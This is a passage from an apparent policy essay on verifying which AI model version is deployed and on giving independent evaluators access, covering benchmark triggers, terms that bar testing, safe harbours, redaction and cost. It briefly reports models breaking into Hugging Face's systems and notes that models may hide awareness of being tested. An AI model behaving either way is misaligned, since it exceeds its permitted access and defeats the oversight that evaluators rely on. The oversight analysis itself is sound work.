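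One objection is that providers will tune their systems to the thresholds. If a full evaluation is required whenever the refusal rate on a known set of prompts changes by five percentage points, a provider can adjust the model until the rate changes by only four, regardless of how its behavior changes on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection and suggest rotating the benchmarks or letting qualified outsiders use private prompts, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

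Small updates can also add up to a large change without any one of them setting off a trigger, as they can under the auditor's list of accepted differences. Regulators should therefore compare every version with the last one that was fully evaluated.

Tuning does not defeat the component trigger, because the trigger has no score to tune. But a large service may change its routing many times a day, and a public list of every change would make the important ones hard to find. The provider could log each change with a digest and publish only those above a certain level, while an auditor checked samples from the full log.

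Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count. The scheme also suits hosted services better than open-weight models, which thousands of people may download and modify.

### Testing without the provider's permission

Outsiders can check a provider's disclosures only if its terms let them test the service, and the terms of six of the nine providers on the Scorecard may not allow this. Cohere rules out use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict competing uses in vaguer language. Companies that host the models can add their own limits. Together AI, for example, bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

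A provider has some reason for such a clause, because a rival could claim to be benchmarking, collect millions of answers and train its own model on them. But an auditor might send only a few hundred prompts to find out whether a snapshot has changed.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. They point to similar protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law.

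A ban on commercial purposes could exclude a paid auditor, or the expense company checking its own supplier, even though both have good reason to test. A better condition would forbid using the answers to train a competing model. Testers should give notice after the test, because a provider that knew the date and the account in advance could treat those requests differently.

The EU code already contains a narrower protection. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they give access for monitoring a model after release. The promise applies only if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. It does not cover a customer who runs a test without being asked.

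### Access to the provider's own records

Tests through the public service can't show what happened before a model's release or inside the company. Regulators can sometimes demand that information. The AI Act lets national authorities see a high-risk system's documentation and logs, and its source code if other checks are insufficient. It also lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models directly. Customers and researchers have no such general right, so they depend on evaluators to whom the company gives access.

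In a proposal published on October 14, 2026, METR asks for internal transcripts and *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model that the developer saved at different stages. Both would help link records. An auditor could hash a checkpoint and compare it with the model in service, or repeat an old test on the exact version that the developer says it examined. Transcripts of the model's work inside the company could show which tools and instructions it actually had.

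METR had already asked for similar material after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Decoder, METR's framework for investigating such incidents requires the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing events, and interviews with staff. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts. Good records should let investigators establish one of those facts, which version ran, within minutes.

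Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for signs of misalignment, argues that outsiders also need to examine a model's internal workings, because a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning. The problem is real and transcripts alone would not solve it, although evaluators have an interest in arguing for more access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only a company's report can't check whether the model it describes is the model in use.

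Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. An evaluator in this position could follow a model from training to release and compare the digests at each stage.

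Anthropic can still redact confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. The arrangement also left room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

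Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgement in place of the missing evidence. A provenance check would leave out much less. An evaluator could publish one sentence confirming that the released model had the same digest as the tested one, and readers could understand it without seeing any training secrets.

### Secrets, privacy, security and cost

Anthropic says it withholds some information relevant to its safety work, either because it could help malicious users or because, like details of computing power and training, it is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is legitimate, since a complete record of how a company trains its models would be valuable to a rival, but a company that can redact records for this reason could also hide an embarrassing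 result.

SB 53 is meant to limit the abuse. A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. Schnabl and colleagues' audits reduce the conflict further by keeping the model secret inside trusted hardware. Secrecy is a poor reason to leave a snapshot's name out of a safety report when customers already type that name into their software.

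Transcripts raise more privacy concerns than digests because they contain what people wrote. The expense agent's logs would include hotel bills, medical receipts and bank details. The company could remove names before an audit, but an auditor looking for misdirected payments would need to know whose account received the money. A reasonable compromise would be to let the auditor search the full logs on the company's premises and take away only the results. If the auditor only needed to know which version ran, the company could hand over the times and manifest digests without any messages.

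Every outsider with access to a model's weights or internal records is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

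Evaluators can reduce this risk without giving up access. METR (2026) restricts most of its services to approved devices and shows researchers transcripts only from the models they have permission to study. A developer can also keep the most sensitive files on its own machines and have the evaluator work there, as Anthropic has begun to do. A break-in at the evaluator's office would then expose notes but not model weights.

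Deep access is expensive. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic adds that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund the evaluators. If the developer pays, the evaluator has the same conflict of interest as a laboratory that certifies its customer's firewall.

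Few companies could afford such a programme, and requiring one from every agent maker would mostly benefit the largest companies. But that money pays for judging whether models are dangerous. Keeping accurate records of the identifiers costs far less, because the expense company's software already has the manifest digest when the agent starts and only has to record it.
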